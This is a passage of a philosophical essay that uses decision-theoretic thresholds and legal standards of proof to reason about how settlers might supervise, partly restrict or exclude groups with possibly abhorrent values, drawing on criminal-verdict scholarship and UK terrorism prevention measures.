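With Smith's figures, the left side is 50/50 = 1 and the right side is 4/6, or about 0.67, so the verdict meets the condition. The condition requires the second threshold to be higher than the first. Equivalently, the middle option must do a larger share of the good that conviction would do than of the harm that conviction would do. Smith's verdict does 60 per cent of the good (6 out of 10) and 50 per cent of the harm (50 out of 100).

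If the middle verdict were worth 0 for a guilty defendant instead of 1, it would do exactly half the good and half the harm of conviction. All three verdicts would then tie at a 0.909 probability of guilt, and at every other probability either acquittal or conviction would be better than the middle verdict. Halving a punishment, or a share of the stars, therefore doesn't by itself create a useful compromise.

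### Thresholds for the four treatments

The same method works for any number of treatments if the settlers list them from mildest to harshest and compare each with the one before it. The losses in this table are invented, and lower numbers are better.

| Treatment | Loss if acceptable | Loss if abhorrent | Threshold for moving up from the previous treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full share | 0 | 100 | None |
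| Supervised full share | 10 | 60 | 10 / (10 + 40) = 0.2 |
| Supervised half share | 40 | 30 | 30 / (30 + 30) = 0.5 |
| Total exclusion | 310 | 0 | 270 / (270 + 30) = 0.9 |

The large jump at the end comes from assuming that a harmless group can still live by its values with half its worlds, but not with none.

Because the thresholds rise, the settlers can start at the lowest one and move up until they reach a step that the evidence doesn't justify. Each earlier step lowers the expected loss, and going further would raise it. Each treatment is therefore the best choice over its own range of evidence. If the thresholds did not rise, at least one treatment would never be the single best choice.

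| Probability of abhorrence | Full share | Supervised full share | Supervised half share | Total exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 15 | 39 | 279 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 25 | 37 | 217 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 40 | 34 | 124 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 50 | 32 | 62 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 57.5 | 30.5 | 15.5 |

The order, with a 0.6 probability of abhorrence, should get a supervised half share, with an expected loss of 34. If the settlers required clear and convincing evidence before halving anyone's share, the order would keep all its worlds under supervision, and the expected loss would be 40. The threshold for supervision is lower than any of the three legal standards. The settlers should send inspectors even to a group with a 0.3 probability of abhorrence, which is probably harmless, because on these figures inspection burdens a harmless group little and prevents a good deal of harm if the group is dangerous.

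Suppose instead that full share and exclusion were the only treatments. Exclusion would add a loss of 310 if the group was acceptable and avoid a loss of 100 if it was abhorrent, so the single threshold would be 310/410, or about 0.756. Adding the two middle treatments lowers the threshold for any restriction to 0.2, where supervision starts, and raises the threshold for exclusion to 0.9. A group with a 0.8 probability of being abhorrent would lose its whole share under the two-treatment system but keep half of it under the four-treatment system. A group at 0.3 would go from no restriction to supervision when the middle treatments were added.

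In general, the single threshold is an average of the separate ones, weighted by how much is at stake in each step, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest. A society can therefore require about 90 per cent confidence for exclusion without accepting anything like Blackstone's ratio. In the table, wrongful exclusion is only 3.1 times as bad as leaving an abhorrent group with a full share. The standard for exclusion is so high because the half share has already prevented most of the harm. Moving from a half share to exclusion would avoid a loss of at most 30, at the risk of adding one of 270.

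Picinali accepts that a middle verdict would make convictions harder to obtain. Leverick (2023), in a review of *Justice In-Between*, objects that this leaves hardly any room for convictions, since English jurors must already be sure of guilt. With Smith's figures, the threshold rises only slightly, from 0.909 to 0.926. But the objection becomes stronger as the middle option improves. If a supervised half share cut the loss from an abhorrent group to 3 instead of 30, the threshold for exclusion would rise to about 0.989. Evidence about a group's future conduct could hardly ever be that strong. That needn't be a defect, because exclusion would then prevent very little additional loss.

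### A treatment that is never the best choice

Now suppose an abhorrent group can do nearly as much damage with half its worlds as with all of them, so the loss under a half share is 55 instead of 30. The step from a supervised full share to a supervised half share still adds a loss of 30 if the group is acceptable, but it now avoids a loss of only 5 if the group is abhorrent, so its threshold is 30/35, or about 0.857. The next step, to exclusion, now avoids a loss of 55, so its threshold falls to 270/325, or about 0.831.

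The thresholds are now in the wrong order. At a probability of 0.84, the evidence would justify replacing a half share with exclusion but not replacing a full share with a half share. The settlers should therefore drop the half share and compare a supervised full share with exclusion. Moving from the first to the second either adds a loss of 300 or avoids a loss of 60, which gives a threshold of about 0.833. The group should keep its full share under supervision below that probability and get nothing above it.

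A weak restriction can be worth having if the next one is extremely harmful when applied to an acceptable group. The half share, for example, did not need to be very effective to stay on the list. Compared with a supervised full share, it adds 30 units of harm for an acceptable group, a tenth of the 300 that exclusion would add. It therefore had to achieve more than a tenth of what exclusion would achieve against an abhorrent group, which means reducing the loss from 60 to below 54.

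### An economic case for more verdicts

Siegel and Strulovici (2016), in *Improving Criminal Trials by Reflecting Residual Doubt*, are much more optimistic about middle options. In their economic model, every year an innocent person spends in prison makes society worse off, while a longer sentence for a guilty person is better up to some ideal length. They propose dividing the people courts already convict into two groups by how much doubt remains, and punishing the more doubtful group less.

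A small example shows why this helps. Suppose courts convict 100 people and give them all the same sentence, which is shorter than the ideal for someone who is certainly guilty. The group whose guilt is more doubtful contains 40 guilty people and 8 innocent ones, and the other group contains 50 guilty people and 2 innocent ones. The courts now shorten each sentence in the doubtful group by a year and lengthen each sentence in the other group by a year. In total, the innocent serve six fewer years and the guilty serve ten more. The courts convict no one they would previously have acquitted, but the two innocent people in the second group each serve an extra year.

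If the courts added only 0.8 of a year, the guilty would serve the same total as before, so deterrence would stay about the same. Siegel and Strulovici show that if deterrence is not a concern and the original sentence was already the best single sentence, the courts could improve on it just by shortening the doubtful group's sentences.

Siegel and Strulovici also drop the requirement that courts punish nobody new, and look for the best three-verdict system. Its two cutoffs lie on either side of the single cutoff in the best two-verdict system, or in special cases coincide with it. The settlers' table has the same pattern, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9 around 0.756. They also find that adding another verdict can always improve a system, however many it already has.

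This is compatible with the failure of the half share, because Siegel and Strulovici let society choose the sentence for each new verdict, whereas the settlers have to take each treatment with whatever effects it has. Siegel and Strulovici's result about cutoffs also assumes that each extra year in prison harms an innocent person more than the last and does less good if the person is guilty. Half a sentence then does less than half the harm and more than half the good, so it automatically passes Picinali's test. The assumption is doubtful even for prison, since the first year may be the worst if an innocent person loses his job and home. For a value system, either part of the assumption could fail. The first inspection might humiliate a harmless order more than all the later ones, or a dangerous order might need only one world to do all the harm it can.

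Siegel and Strulovici also claim that a third verdict generally makes evidence more valuable. For the settlers, this depends on the inquiry. Suppose they could commission a short one that would move the probability for the order from 0.6 to either 0.45 or 0.75, with equal chances. If full share and exclusion were the only options, the inquiry would be worthless, because the order would keep its full share whatever the inquiry found. With all four treatments, the inquiry could change the decision and would reduce the expected loss from 34 to 32.5. However, an inquiry that settled the question completely would save only 34 with four treatments, compared with 60 with two, because the middle treatments already reduce the expected loss from being unsure.

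In the model in *Judicial Mechanism Design* (Siegel and Strulovici, 2023), two verdicts and a well-chosen plea bargain do better than any number of verdicts without a plea bargain. This is the most awkward result for a proposal with many tiers. A prosecutor offers a sentence that a guilty defendant finds just as good as going to trial. An innocent defendant refuses it because he has a better chance of acquittal, so accepting the offer identifies a defendant as guilty. Siegel and Strulovici suggest that similar forces may help explain why real courts have both binary verdicts and plea bargains.

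The settlers could copy this by offering a supervised half share to any group that admits it would torture apostates. The other groups would face an inquiry, with exclusion as the penalty. The order's leaders presumably know whether they mean their founding text literally, which is the private knowledge the scheme needs. But they don't know what their successors will want, so a confession can't reveal that.

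Siegel and Strulovici acknowledge that innocent defendants may also accept a plea bargain if they fear risk more than the guilty do, or if the sentence after a trial is too harsh. Similarly, a harmless order facing the loss of every world might confess to something it would never do. The result suggests that there may be better ways to assign the middle treatment than by the strength of the evidence. It doesn't show that the settlers should use only full shares and exclusion, because the plea is itself a middle treatment.

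### If nobody can measure the losses

Nobody has measured how bad it would be to deprive a harmless order of its worlds, let alone on the same scale as torture. Picinali faces a similar objection, because theories of punishment disagree about what each verdict is worth. According to Roberts's (2024) review of *Justice In-Between*, Picinali replies that the ranking of the outcomes and how they compare with each other matter, not their actual values.

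If the settlers multiplied every loss in their table by a thousand, no threshold would change. They could also add 500 to every loss in the abhorrent column to account for the harm an abhorrent group would do on Earth whatever the settlers decided about the stars. The thresholds would still be the same, because the formula uses only the differences in loss between treatments.

Whether a middle treatment has a range of its own doesn't depend on how harms to acceptable groups compare with harms from abhorrent groups, because the superiority condition compares each kind of harm only with itself. If some settlers thought torture ten times as bad as the table implies, they would multiply the abhorrent column by ten. The thresholds would fall to about 0.02, 0.09 and 0.47, but they would still rise with the severity of the treatment. People who disagree greatly about how to weigh wrongful exclusion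 against wrongful inclusion can therefore agree that all four treatments are worth having. This partly answers Smith's worry that the value of correct blame and the disvalue of incorrect blame may not belong on the same numerical scale. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the two can't be weighed against each other at all, because then there would be no thresholds.

But the settlers need more than a ranking of the outcomes. A half share with a loss of 30 and one with a loss of 55 both rank between a supervised full share and exclusion, but only the first is ever useful. To tell them apart, the settlers would have to know roughly how much harm an abhorrent group could do with half its worlds, which is a question of fact. Picinali makes a similar concession about his own proposal, an acquittal that allows a retrial if new evidence appears. He argues that this verdict is harder on the guilty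 than on the innocent, but Roberts quotes him as admitting that this "is no guarantee of actual superiority". To show that the verdict is actually superior, he would need a complete set of values, which depend on which theory of punishment is correct.

Locating the thresholds is harder still, because it depends on comparing the two columns. Exclusion needs proof at about the criminal standard on the original figures, but less than a preponderance if torture is ten times as bad. Picinali points out that people already score things like student essays and job performance, but Roberts doubts that anyone could meaningfully do the same for verdicts. Roberts seems right that a single precise figure would be bogus, though a range may be enough for some decisions.

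Suppose the settlers agree only that the losses in the abhorrent column could be anywhere from half to twice those in the table. The threshold for a half share then lies between about 0.33 and 0.67, and the threshold for exclusion between about 0.82 and 0.95. A group with a 0.75 probability of abhorrence should get a supervised half share anywhere in these ranges, so the settlers can agree on how to treat it even if they still disagree about values. They can't agree on the religious order, because its probability of 0.6 falls within the range for the half-share threshold. Settlers who give the least weight to the harm from an abhorrent group would let the order keep all its worlds under supervision, and the others would take half.

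## Can supervision and partial shares each have a threshold of their own?

Supervision and partial shares each depend on an assumption in the settlers' loss table. For a harmless group, the table lists a loss of only 10 for inspection and only another 30 for losing half its worlds, compared with 310 for losing all of them. If either assumption is wrong, the corresponding treatment may not be the best choice at any probability.

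### Burdening the guilty more than the innocent

Picinali faced the same problem with middle verdicts in criminal trials. He proposes conditional acquittal for defendants whose probability of guilt falls just short of what conviction requires. Prosecutors could retry these defendants if they found strong new evidence, which they could never do after a full acquittal.

The condition is the same for everyone, but as Roberts explains, the guilty have more to fear from it. They may have left undiscovered traces, whereas strong new evidence against an innocent person would have to be planted, forged or misleading. Suppose such evidence turns up against 20 per cent of the guilty people who receive this verdict and 1 per cent of the innocent ones, and every retrial ends in conviction. The verdict then does 20 per cent of the good and 1 per cent of the harm that convicting everyone at once would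 do, so it easily meets the superiority condition. Innocent people would also live with the threat of a second trial, but the verdict would fail the superiority condition only if that worry did nearly a fifth as much harm as a conviction.

English law allows retrials on compelling new evidence, and Picinali would restrict them to people with a conditional acquittal. He argues that if the first case was very weak, even strong new evidence would leave too much doubt to justify the distress of a second trial. Leverick objects that this restriction would have blocked the retrial for the murder of Stephen Lawrence, where a weak case ended in acquittal and new forensic techniques later led to convictions. The settlers should probably side with Leverick and never make a full share irrevocable, since they would be judging each group before it had any worlds to misuse.

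Supervision can have the same advantage as conditional acquittal. Inspectors who intervene only to stop torture will obstruct a group that wants to torture apostates and hardly affect one that doesn't.

That changes if being watched is itself harmful. Suppose the order's central rite is valid only when no outsider can see or hear it. Inspectors would then end the rite for harmless believers as well as torturers. If the other steps in the table stay the same, a supervised full share has a range of its own only while the harm of inspection to an acceptable group is less than 40. At 40, its threshold reaches 0.5, where the half share's range begins.

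If inspection raised an acceptable group's loss under a supervised full share to 200, the group would lose 230 under a supervised half share and 310 under exclusion. Neither supervised treatment would ever be the best choice, because both include the same inspections. The settlers would therefore choose between an unsupervised full share and exclusion, at a single threshold of about 0.756.

Less intrusive methods may avoid this. The settlers could check that everyone who leaves the faith arrives safely somewhere else, which would reveal the torture of apostates without exposing any rites. But this check would miss anyone the order never let leave, so protecting privacy might make supervision less effective.

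Supervision also publicly marks a group as suspect. Such suspicion can harm someone even after an acquittal, as in *Sekanina v Austria*, a human-rights case that *Conditional Acquittal* (2024) discusses. An Austrian jury voted seven to one to acquit a man of murdering his wife, but a court refused to compensate him for his time in custody because serious suspicion remained. Under European human-rights law, a court violates the presumption of innocence by voicing such suspicion after an acquittal. The settlers could reduce the stigma by inspecting every group occasionally and the suspect ones more often.

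### What the settlers can learn from supervision

The loss table treats supervision only as a way to prevent harm, but inspectors also gather evidence. Suppose the settlers think a group has a 0.4 probability of being abhorrent, and their check flags 80 per cent of abhorrent groups and 10 per cent of acceptable ones.

Of 1,000 groups like this, 400 would be abhorrent. The check flags 320 of the abhorrent groups and 60 of the 600 acceptable ones, so the probability that a flagged group is abhorrent is 320/380, or 0.84. A second, independent check flags about 256 of those 320 and 6 of those 60, so the probability rises to 0.98 for a group that both checks flag. The first check clears 80 abhorrent groups and 540 acceptable ones, so the probability that a group it clears is abhorrent is 0.13.

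| Evidence | Probability of abhorrence | Best treatment with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No flag on the first check | 0.13 | Full share |
| Before any check | 0.40 | Supervised full share |
| One flag | 0.84 | Supervised half share |
| Two independent flags | 0.98 | Total exclusion |

The first check alone can therefore end supervision or lead to the group losing half its worlds. On the settlers' figures, it reduces the expected loss from 30 to 20, not counting any loss from the check itself. A check can be worthwhile even below the threshold for supervision. At a probability of 0.1, the settlers should choose a full share if they can learn nothing more, and their expected loss is 10. If they could check the group and supervise it only after a flag, the expected loss would be 7.7, so the check would be worth making if it added less than 2.3 to that loss. The 0.2 threshold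 applies to supervision that prevents harm but yields no evidence.

The jump to 0.98 rests on the strong assumption that the two checks are independent. If the first flag came from a misunderstanding of the group's secret rites, a second inspector might easily make the same mistake. Suppose a harmless group that has received one flag has a 50 per cent chance of receiving another, while an abhorrent group still has an 80 per cent chance. Two flags then raise the probability that the group is abhorrent to about 0.895, just short of the threshold for exclusion, and a second flag from the same inspector would be even weaker evidence.

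An abhorrent group may also behave well until the inspectors leave. If this reduces its chance of being flagged from 80 to 20 per cent, a clean inspection lowers the settlers' estimate that the group is abhorrent only from 0.4 to 0.37, and they should keep supervising. The better supervision deters harm, the less the settlers can learn from the group's good behaviour about what it would do unsupervised.

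But the settlers can't treat every clean inspection as meaningless and every flag as damning. In the original example, the group has a 38 per cent chance of a flag, which would raise the estimate to 0.84, and a 62 per cent chance of no flag, which would lower it to 0.13. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.4, the settlers' starting estimate. If no result could lower the estimate, no result could raise it either, and supervision would produce no evidence.

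### The British experience

British ministers have supervised terrorism suspects outside the criminal courts since 2005, first through control orders and then through terrorism prevention and investigation measures, or TPIMs. In Parallel Parliament's *Counter-Terrorism and Sentencing Bill Debate* (2021), Lord Anderson, a former independent reviewer of these laws, lists some of the restrictions. They include an electronic tag, a fixed place to spend the night, limits on whom the person may meet, and sometimes a forced move to another part of the country, and it is a crime to break any of them.

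Parliament has repeatedly changed how sure the Home Secretary must be that someone is or has been involved in terrorism-related activity. Most of this history comes from *Note on Counter-Terrorism and Sentencing Bill* (2020), which Hall wrote as the independent reviewer.

| Date | Measure | Standard | Background or reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2005 | Control orders | Reasonable grounds for suspecting | The courts had ruled against detaining foreign suspects without trial |
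| December 2011 | TPIMs, without forced moves | Reasonable belief | The Conservatives had promised "a correction in favour of liberty" |
| February 2015 | TPIMs, with forced moves restored | Satisfied on the balance of probabilities | Anderson had advised that the standard could and should be higher |
| 2020 (proposal) | TPIMs without the two-year limit | Reasonable grounds for suspecting | Ministers wanted more flexibility against faster threats |
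| June 2021 | TPIMs | Reasonable belief | Peers had strongly opposed the proposed standard |

The official notes to the *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011* call reasonable belief a higher test than reasonable suspicion. Hall explains that the suspicion test requires the minister to believe only that the person may be a terrorist. The suspicion test also differs in kind from proving a fact to a set standard. In a 2011 control order case that New Law Journal summarises, the High Court said that suspicion could rest on a mixture of certain, probable and merely suspicious facts. The settlers therefore can't simply equate reasonable suspicion with a probability of 0.2 or any other figure.

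The *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015* changed the standard. Anderson thought the new standard meant the same in practice as reasonable belief. If so, returning to the 2011 wording in 2021 made little difference, and the real dispute was whether ministers should be able to act on suspicion alone.

The UK Government's *Changes to TPIM Standard of Proof and Time Limit* (2021) gives three situations in which the suspicion test might help. Police might arrest a suspected radicaliser but lack the evidence to prosecute, someone might move quickly from consuming terrorist material to being dangerous, or a fighter might return from Syria, where evidence is hard to collect. The first situation provides the best argument for supervising on weak evidence, because a TPIM would contain the risk while investigators looked for stronger evidence.

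But Anderson pointed out that, by the government's own account, the existing standard had not once in almost ten years stopped ministers from imposing a TPIM they wanted. Hall doubted that the change would save much work, and argued that harsher measures called for more safeguards.

Parliament has not always followed Hall's principle. In 2015 it restored forced moves and raised the standard, as a graded scheme would require. But in 2011 it had raised the standard while making the measures milder, and the 2020 proposal would have lowered the standard while allowing the measures to last indefinitely. Officials had come closer to a graded scheme with what Hall calls "new variant" TPIMs, in which they imposed fewer restrictions and hoped they would then have to prove less of the person's history. No court had tested this practice when Hall reviewed it.

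Supervision has also produced less evidence than the settlers' example suggests. Anderson said that fresh evidence rarely emerged during control orders and TPIMs, and that some people might lie low until the measures expired. The government also worried about this and wanted to remove the two-year limit, partly because it had sometimes needed up to 16 months to impose a new TPIM after an old one ended.

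Without a limit, however, officials may be reluctant to release anyone. Of the 45 people under control orders between 2005 and 2011, 15 were under them for more than two years and three for more than four. Anderson asked who would want to be the civil servant who recommended release. He found that the later two-year limit had made officials think seriously about jobs, courses and new friends for the people they supervised. In Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *TL v SSHD Final Judgment* (2022), a man under a TPIM argued that he had no meaningful way to show that the grounds for it no longer applied. The settlers would need to decide in advance what would count as evidence in a group's favour.

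One of Anderson's amendments would have let ministers act on reasonable suspicion for the first year but required the balance of probabilities after that. This would suit the settlers quite well, because the first year of inspections yields the most information, while the burden on a harmless group may grow with each year. The settlers could begin supervising the group at 0.4 and stop after a year unless the evidence had raised the probability above 0.5. The drawback is that a patient abhorrent group could end the supervision by behaving for a year.

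Breaches of supervision create another difficulty. 2 Hare Court (2026), a London barristers' chambers, reports a Court of Appeal ruling that a judge sentencing someone for breaking the terms of a TPIM must treat the harm or risk as very serious because of the conditions the minister had to satisfy before imposing the measure. The minister's belief can therefore increase a criminal sentence. If the settlers similarly treated a missed inspection as proof of abhorrence, their original suspicion would make a minor breach look like strong new evidence.

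### Half the worlds and half the harm

Supervision changes what a group can do with its worlds, while a partial share changes how many it has. Suppose an acceptable group loses value, and an abhorrent one loses the power to do harm, in proportion to the worlds they give up. The loss from a supervised half share is then halfway between the losses from a supervised full share and from exclusion. That loss is 160 for an acceptable group, compared with 40 in the original table, and still 30 for an abhorrent one.

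Moving to a half share and moving from there to exclusion now each add a loss of 150 if the group is acceptable and avoid a loss of 30 if it is abhorrent, so both thresholds are 150/180, or about 0.833. The half share is therefore never better than both alternatives, just as a verdict that does exactly half the good and half the harm of conviction is never better than both conviction and acquittal.

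The half share still has a threshold of its own if the first worlds are worth more to a harmless group than later ones. Suppose value grows with the square root of the number of worlds, so half of them provide about 71 per cent of the value. If harm is still proportional to resources, the half share is best between about 0.75 and 0.88. The table compares this with the other cases.

| Effect of halving the share | Loss if acceptable | Loss if abhorrent | Threshold for half share | Threshold for exclusion |
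|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 40 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Value and harm both halve | 160 | 30 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Value falls by 29%, harm halves | 97.9 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Value halves, harm falls by 29% | 160 | 42.4 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

In the last row, the thresholds are in the wrong order, so the half share is again never the best option. If value and harm both fell by 29 per cent, both thresholds would be 0.83. Diminishing returns therefore help only if they affect value more strongly than harm.

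Supervision and partial shares can probably each have their own threshold for a religious community that wants enough room for its families, schools and temples. But Forethought gives examples of people whose desires might never level off. Someone might consider 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or collect galaxies for their own sake. Altruistic aims may also be nearly proportional to resources, because twice as many worlds could hold twice as many happy people. A total utilitarian limited to a half share would therefore lose almost half of everything, even though the view might be entirely acceptable.

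Some people also want more than their rivals have. In another of Forethought's examples, they compete to have the most galaxy-sized art installations. Losing a few worlds could mean losing nearly everything they wanted, so their returns would increase with the size of their share.

The harm could follow any of these patterns too. If the order would torture a fixed fraction of its population, fewer worlds should mean fewer victims. If it only wants to make an example of its most prominent apostates, one planet is enough, and halving its share would not reduce the harm. The settlers need separate estimates of how value and harm depend on resources before they can decide whether partial shares are useful.

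### Choosing the size of the share

The settlers don't have to choose between a full share, half and nothing. Let s be the fraction of its normal share that a group receives, from 0 to 1. Suppose an acceptable group produces value of 2√s, while an abhorrent one does harm equal to s. The settlers should choose the s that maximises

(1 − p) × 2√s − p × s.

They should keep adding worlds until the expected value of the next small amount, (1 − p)/√s, has fallen to its expected harm, p. This happens when

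s = ((1 − p)/p)².

If p is 0.5 or less, the formula gives 1 or more, so the group receives its full share. Above 0.5, the best share falls rapidly.

| Probability of abhorrence | Best share in this model | Share proportional to probability of being acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

If each group's share were scaled by its probability of being acceptable, a group with a 0.6 probability of abhorrence would get 40 per cent of its share. The model happens to give a similar figure in this case, but it gives far larger shares than that rule to groups that are probably acceptable and much smaller shares to groups with a 0.9 probability of abhorrence.

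The best share is above zero as long as there is any chance that the group is acceptable. Each additional unit of resources adds the same harm, but its value grows without limit as the share approaches zero, so a small enough share is always worth the risk.

Total exclusion therefore needs a further reason, such as a harm that even the smallest share would make possible. Suppose an abhorrent group does harm in proportion to its share, with a full share doing harm of 1, and does extra harm F if it has any worlds at all. The settlers should exclude the group if F exceeds the share the formula would otherwise give. At 0.6, F would have to exceed 0.44, but at 0.9 about 0.012 would be enough. A group that needed only one laboratory to build a terrible weapon could easily meet this condition.

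The square-root curve may also exaggerate the value of a very small share. One per cent of a star system might not support a community. If the first small portion was worth at most nine times the harm it could do, the settlers should give the group nothing once the probability of abhorrence exceeded 0.9. The conclusion that everyone should receive something therefore depends on an assumption about tiny shares, and intuitions about these are probably the least reliable.

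As with the original four treatments, the threshold for exclusion depends on the other options available. If the only options in this model were a full share, a half share and exclusion, a half share would be best from about 0.54 to 0.74, and exclusion would be best above that. Adding a one-tenth share would raise the threshold for exclusion to about 0.86.

A continuous scale leaves no such gaps between the options, but it makes every small change in the evidence matter. Raising the estimate from 0.60 to 0.61 would cut the group's share from 44 to 41 per cent, so the two sides might keep arguing over a difference no tribunal could measure. Many small cuts could also amount to exclusion. A few fixed fractions would be less exact but easier to administer.

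### Half the guilt and part of the damages

Legal scholars have proposed similar systems for criminal trials. In *Half the Guilt*, Fisher argues that courts' all-or-nothing treatment of guilt is conventional rather than natural. A court could instead find someone "probably guilty" and reduce the punishment accordingly. She explores three hypothetical versions of this system, covering both trials and plea bargaining.

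The idea has a long history. Roberts notes that the eighteenth-century reformer Cesare Beccaria would have banished people who were very likely, but not certainly, guilty of terrible crimes. Smith writes that judges in late medieval Europe could also impose lighter punishments when the evidence fell short of full proof, and that this practice arose when many people thought the requirements for full proof were too strict.

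Smith has an example that makes such compromises look absurd. A school principal gives Roger a week's detention for defacing textbooks, then cuts it to two days when she hears that he might have an alibi. If she doubts that Roger did it, he shouldn't be in detention at all. A partial share would be equally absurd if it were a punishment for possibly having abhorrent values. It makes more sense as a precaution, like a quarantine.

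Another objection is that graded punishment gives the state power over people whom it has not proved guilty. Siegel and Strulovici (2019), in *The Economic Case for Probability-Based Sentencing*, report that Fisher herself considers this a strong argument against such a system. They propose reserving the middle verdict for people whom courts already convict, and show that this can improve on the best two-verdict system without lengthening anyone's sentence, even if deterrence is a major aim.

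The settlers could do the same by starting with two treatments, full share and exclusion, divided at about 0.756, and then giving a supervised half share to the groups between 0.756 and 0.9. For a group at 0.8, this would cut the expected loss from 62 to 32. No group would be worse off than under the two-treatment system. But the religious order, at 0.6, would keep all its worlds without supervision, with an expected loss of 60, when a supervised half share would reduce it to 34. The society would give up much of the benefit of graded treatment to limit its own power.

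Tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful injuries, already uses proportional payments in some cases. Siegel and Strulovici mention two examples, including the loss-of-chance doctrine, which may allow a patient to receive damages for a reduced chance of recovery. Suppose a doctor's negligence reduces a patient's chance of survival from 40 to 10 per cent, and the patient dies. Under the preponderance of the evidence standard, his family might receive nothing, because he would probably have died anyway. A court that compensates for the lost chance might award 30 per cent of the full damages.

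The other is market-share liability, for people who can't identify which company made the product that injured them. If three companies sold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a harmful drug, each might pay that percentage of a patient's damages. Over many cases, each company would pay roughly the cost of the injuries its pills had caused, even though no one knew which company had injured which patient.

The errors would not cancel out in this way for value systems. Suppose 100 groups each have a 0.6 probability of being abhorrent, and the settlers give every group 40 per cent of a normal share. Together the groups receive 40 shares, which is what the 40 acceptable groups should have had, but the acceptable groups would hold only 16 of them and the abhorrent groups 24. It matters a great deal who controls a world, whereas injured patients are little affected by which company's money they receive.

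### Shares that are small for other reasons

A company might also pay 30 per cent of the damages because it definitely caused 30 per cent of the injury. It would pay the same amount as under market-share liability, but the reason would not be uncertainty. The religious order could likewise receive fewer worlds than it wants because other groups have claims too.

Suppose ten groups with equal claims, including the order, each want all 100 available star systems. The order should get ten of them even if everyone is certain its values are acceptable. The settlers need a fair rule for dividing the systems, but they don't have to prove anything about the order. If they then reduce its ten systems to five because they suspect it of abhorrent values, this second reduction needs a standard of proof, and the burden falls on whoever wants it. The settlers can tell the two kinds of reduction apart by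 asking whether they would still make the reduction if they knew the group's values were acceptable.

They should also record the two decisions separately. Otherwise a majority could give an unpopular group five systems, call this a fair division, and never have to prove its suspicions. The group wouldn't know whether to dispute the evidence or the size of everyone else's claims, or how much it should get back if an inquiry later cleared it.

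The other nine groups shouldn't automatically receive the five systems withheld on suspicion, since each would gain from accusing the order. The settlers could hold the systems in reserve while the inspectors worked and return them if the evidence improved. A wrongful reduction would then do less harm to an acceptable group, which would lower the threshold for imposing a half share.

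## Does total exclusion always need the strongest proof?

It seems obvious that taking away a value system's whole share should require the most proof. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Total exclusion is the harshest of the four treatments, so wrongful exclusion is the worst kind of wrongful restriction.
2. The worse a mistake would be, the more proof a society should require before it risks making that mistake.
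3. Therefore, exclusion needs the most proof.

The settlers' loss table supports the first premise, since an acceptable group loses 310 under exclusion and only 40 under a supervised half share. The second premise is true if everything else stays the same, but it leaves out the harm that a society allows by doing nothing. That harm is B in the threshold formula, C / (C + B), so a larger harm lowers the threshold. Harlan himself compared wrongful convictions with wrongful acquittals when he defended the criminal standard.

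Multiplying every loss from an abhorrent group by ten, as before, lowers the thresholds to about 0.02, 0.09 and 0.47. Each group in the following table then gets a harsher treatment.

| Probability of abhorrence | Best treatment with the original losses | Best treatment with tenfold losses from abhorrent groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Full share | Supervised full share |
| 0.3 | Supervised full share | Supervised half share |
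| 0.48 | Supervised full share | Total exclusion |
| 0.6 | Supervised half share | Total exclusion |

Exclusion still needs more proof than the milder restrictions, but it no longer needs a preponderance of the evidence. If the settlers judged 100 groups, each with a 0.48 probability of being abhorrent, they would exclude all of them, including about 52 that were acceptable. If the losses were a hundred times as large, the threshold for exclusion would be about 0.08.

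So the conclusion is right about treatments of a single group, once the settlers have dropped any treatment that is never the best choice. It is wrong if it means that exclusion always needs something like proof beyond reasonable doubt. It can also be wrong when the settlers compare different groups. Suppose they suspect a second group of a much milder abhorrent aim, with losses a tenth of those in the original table. They would need a probability of about 0.71 to supervise the second group, but only 0.47 to exclude the first group.

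The harm from an abhorrent group lowers the threshold only if it is large compared with the harm of wrongful exclusion, which could also be enormous. If the correct moral view is as alien to most people as Forethought suspects, the settlers might exclude the few who hold it and lose most of the future's potential value.

### Lower standards for the worst crimes

Legal scholars have made the same argument about crime. Ross (2023) recounts in *Criminal Proof* that Erik Lillquist opened a 2002 article with a quotation warning that it is dangerous to prefer ten wrongful acquittals to one wrongful conviction when suicide bombers might obtain biological weapons. Because punishment has an upper limit, someone who kills a few people may receive the same sentence as someone who blows up Times Square. A wrongful conviction would then harm an innocent person about equally in either case, but a wrongful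 acquittal could lead to far more harm in the second, which suggests a lower standard of proof for the worse crime.

Exclusion is a ceiling too. The settlers can't take more than a group's whole share, however terrible they think its plans are.

Larry Laudan's argument concerns crimes that offenders are likely to repeat. He estimated that seven violent crimes follow a wrongful acquittal, and suggested that a wrongful conviction might harm the innocent person about as much as those crimes harm their victims. Walen (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, calculates the resulting threshold for conviction. A wrongful conviction usually also leaves the real criminal free, so it is twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and the threshold is 2/3, or about 67 per cent.

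Walen thinks this threshold is too low, even on Laudan's own approach. Seven is at the high end of the estimates, and other offenders may commit some of the crimes a prisoner would have committed. Prisoners also assault one another, which makes prison worse for an innocent person and less effective at preventing violence. These corrections raise the threshold to about 75 per cent. If Laudan also undervalued the harm of a wrongful conviction by a factor of three, it rises to 90 per cent, the usual reading of proof beyond reasonable doubt. *Laudan’s Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* disputes his claim that the criminal standard leads courts to acquit many guilty defendants.

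Part of Laudan's calculation doesn't apply to the settlers. When a court convicts the wrong man of a robbery, the robber remains free, but wrongly excluding a harmless order doesn't let a guilty one escape. If wrongful exclusion were otherwise as bad as wrongful inclusion, the threshold would be 0.5 rather than 0.67. But another claimant with abhorrent values may take over the excluded order's worlds, much as another offender may take a prisoner's place. Exclusion would then prevent less harm than the table assumes.

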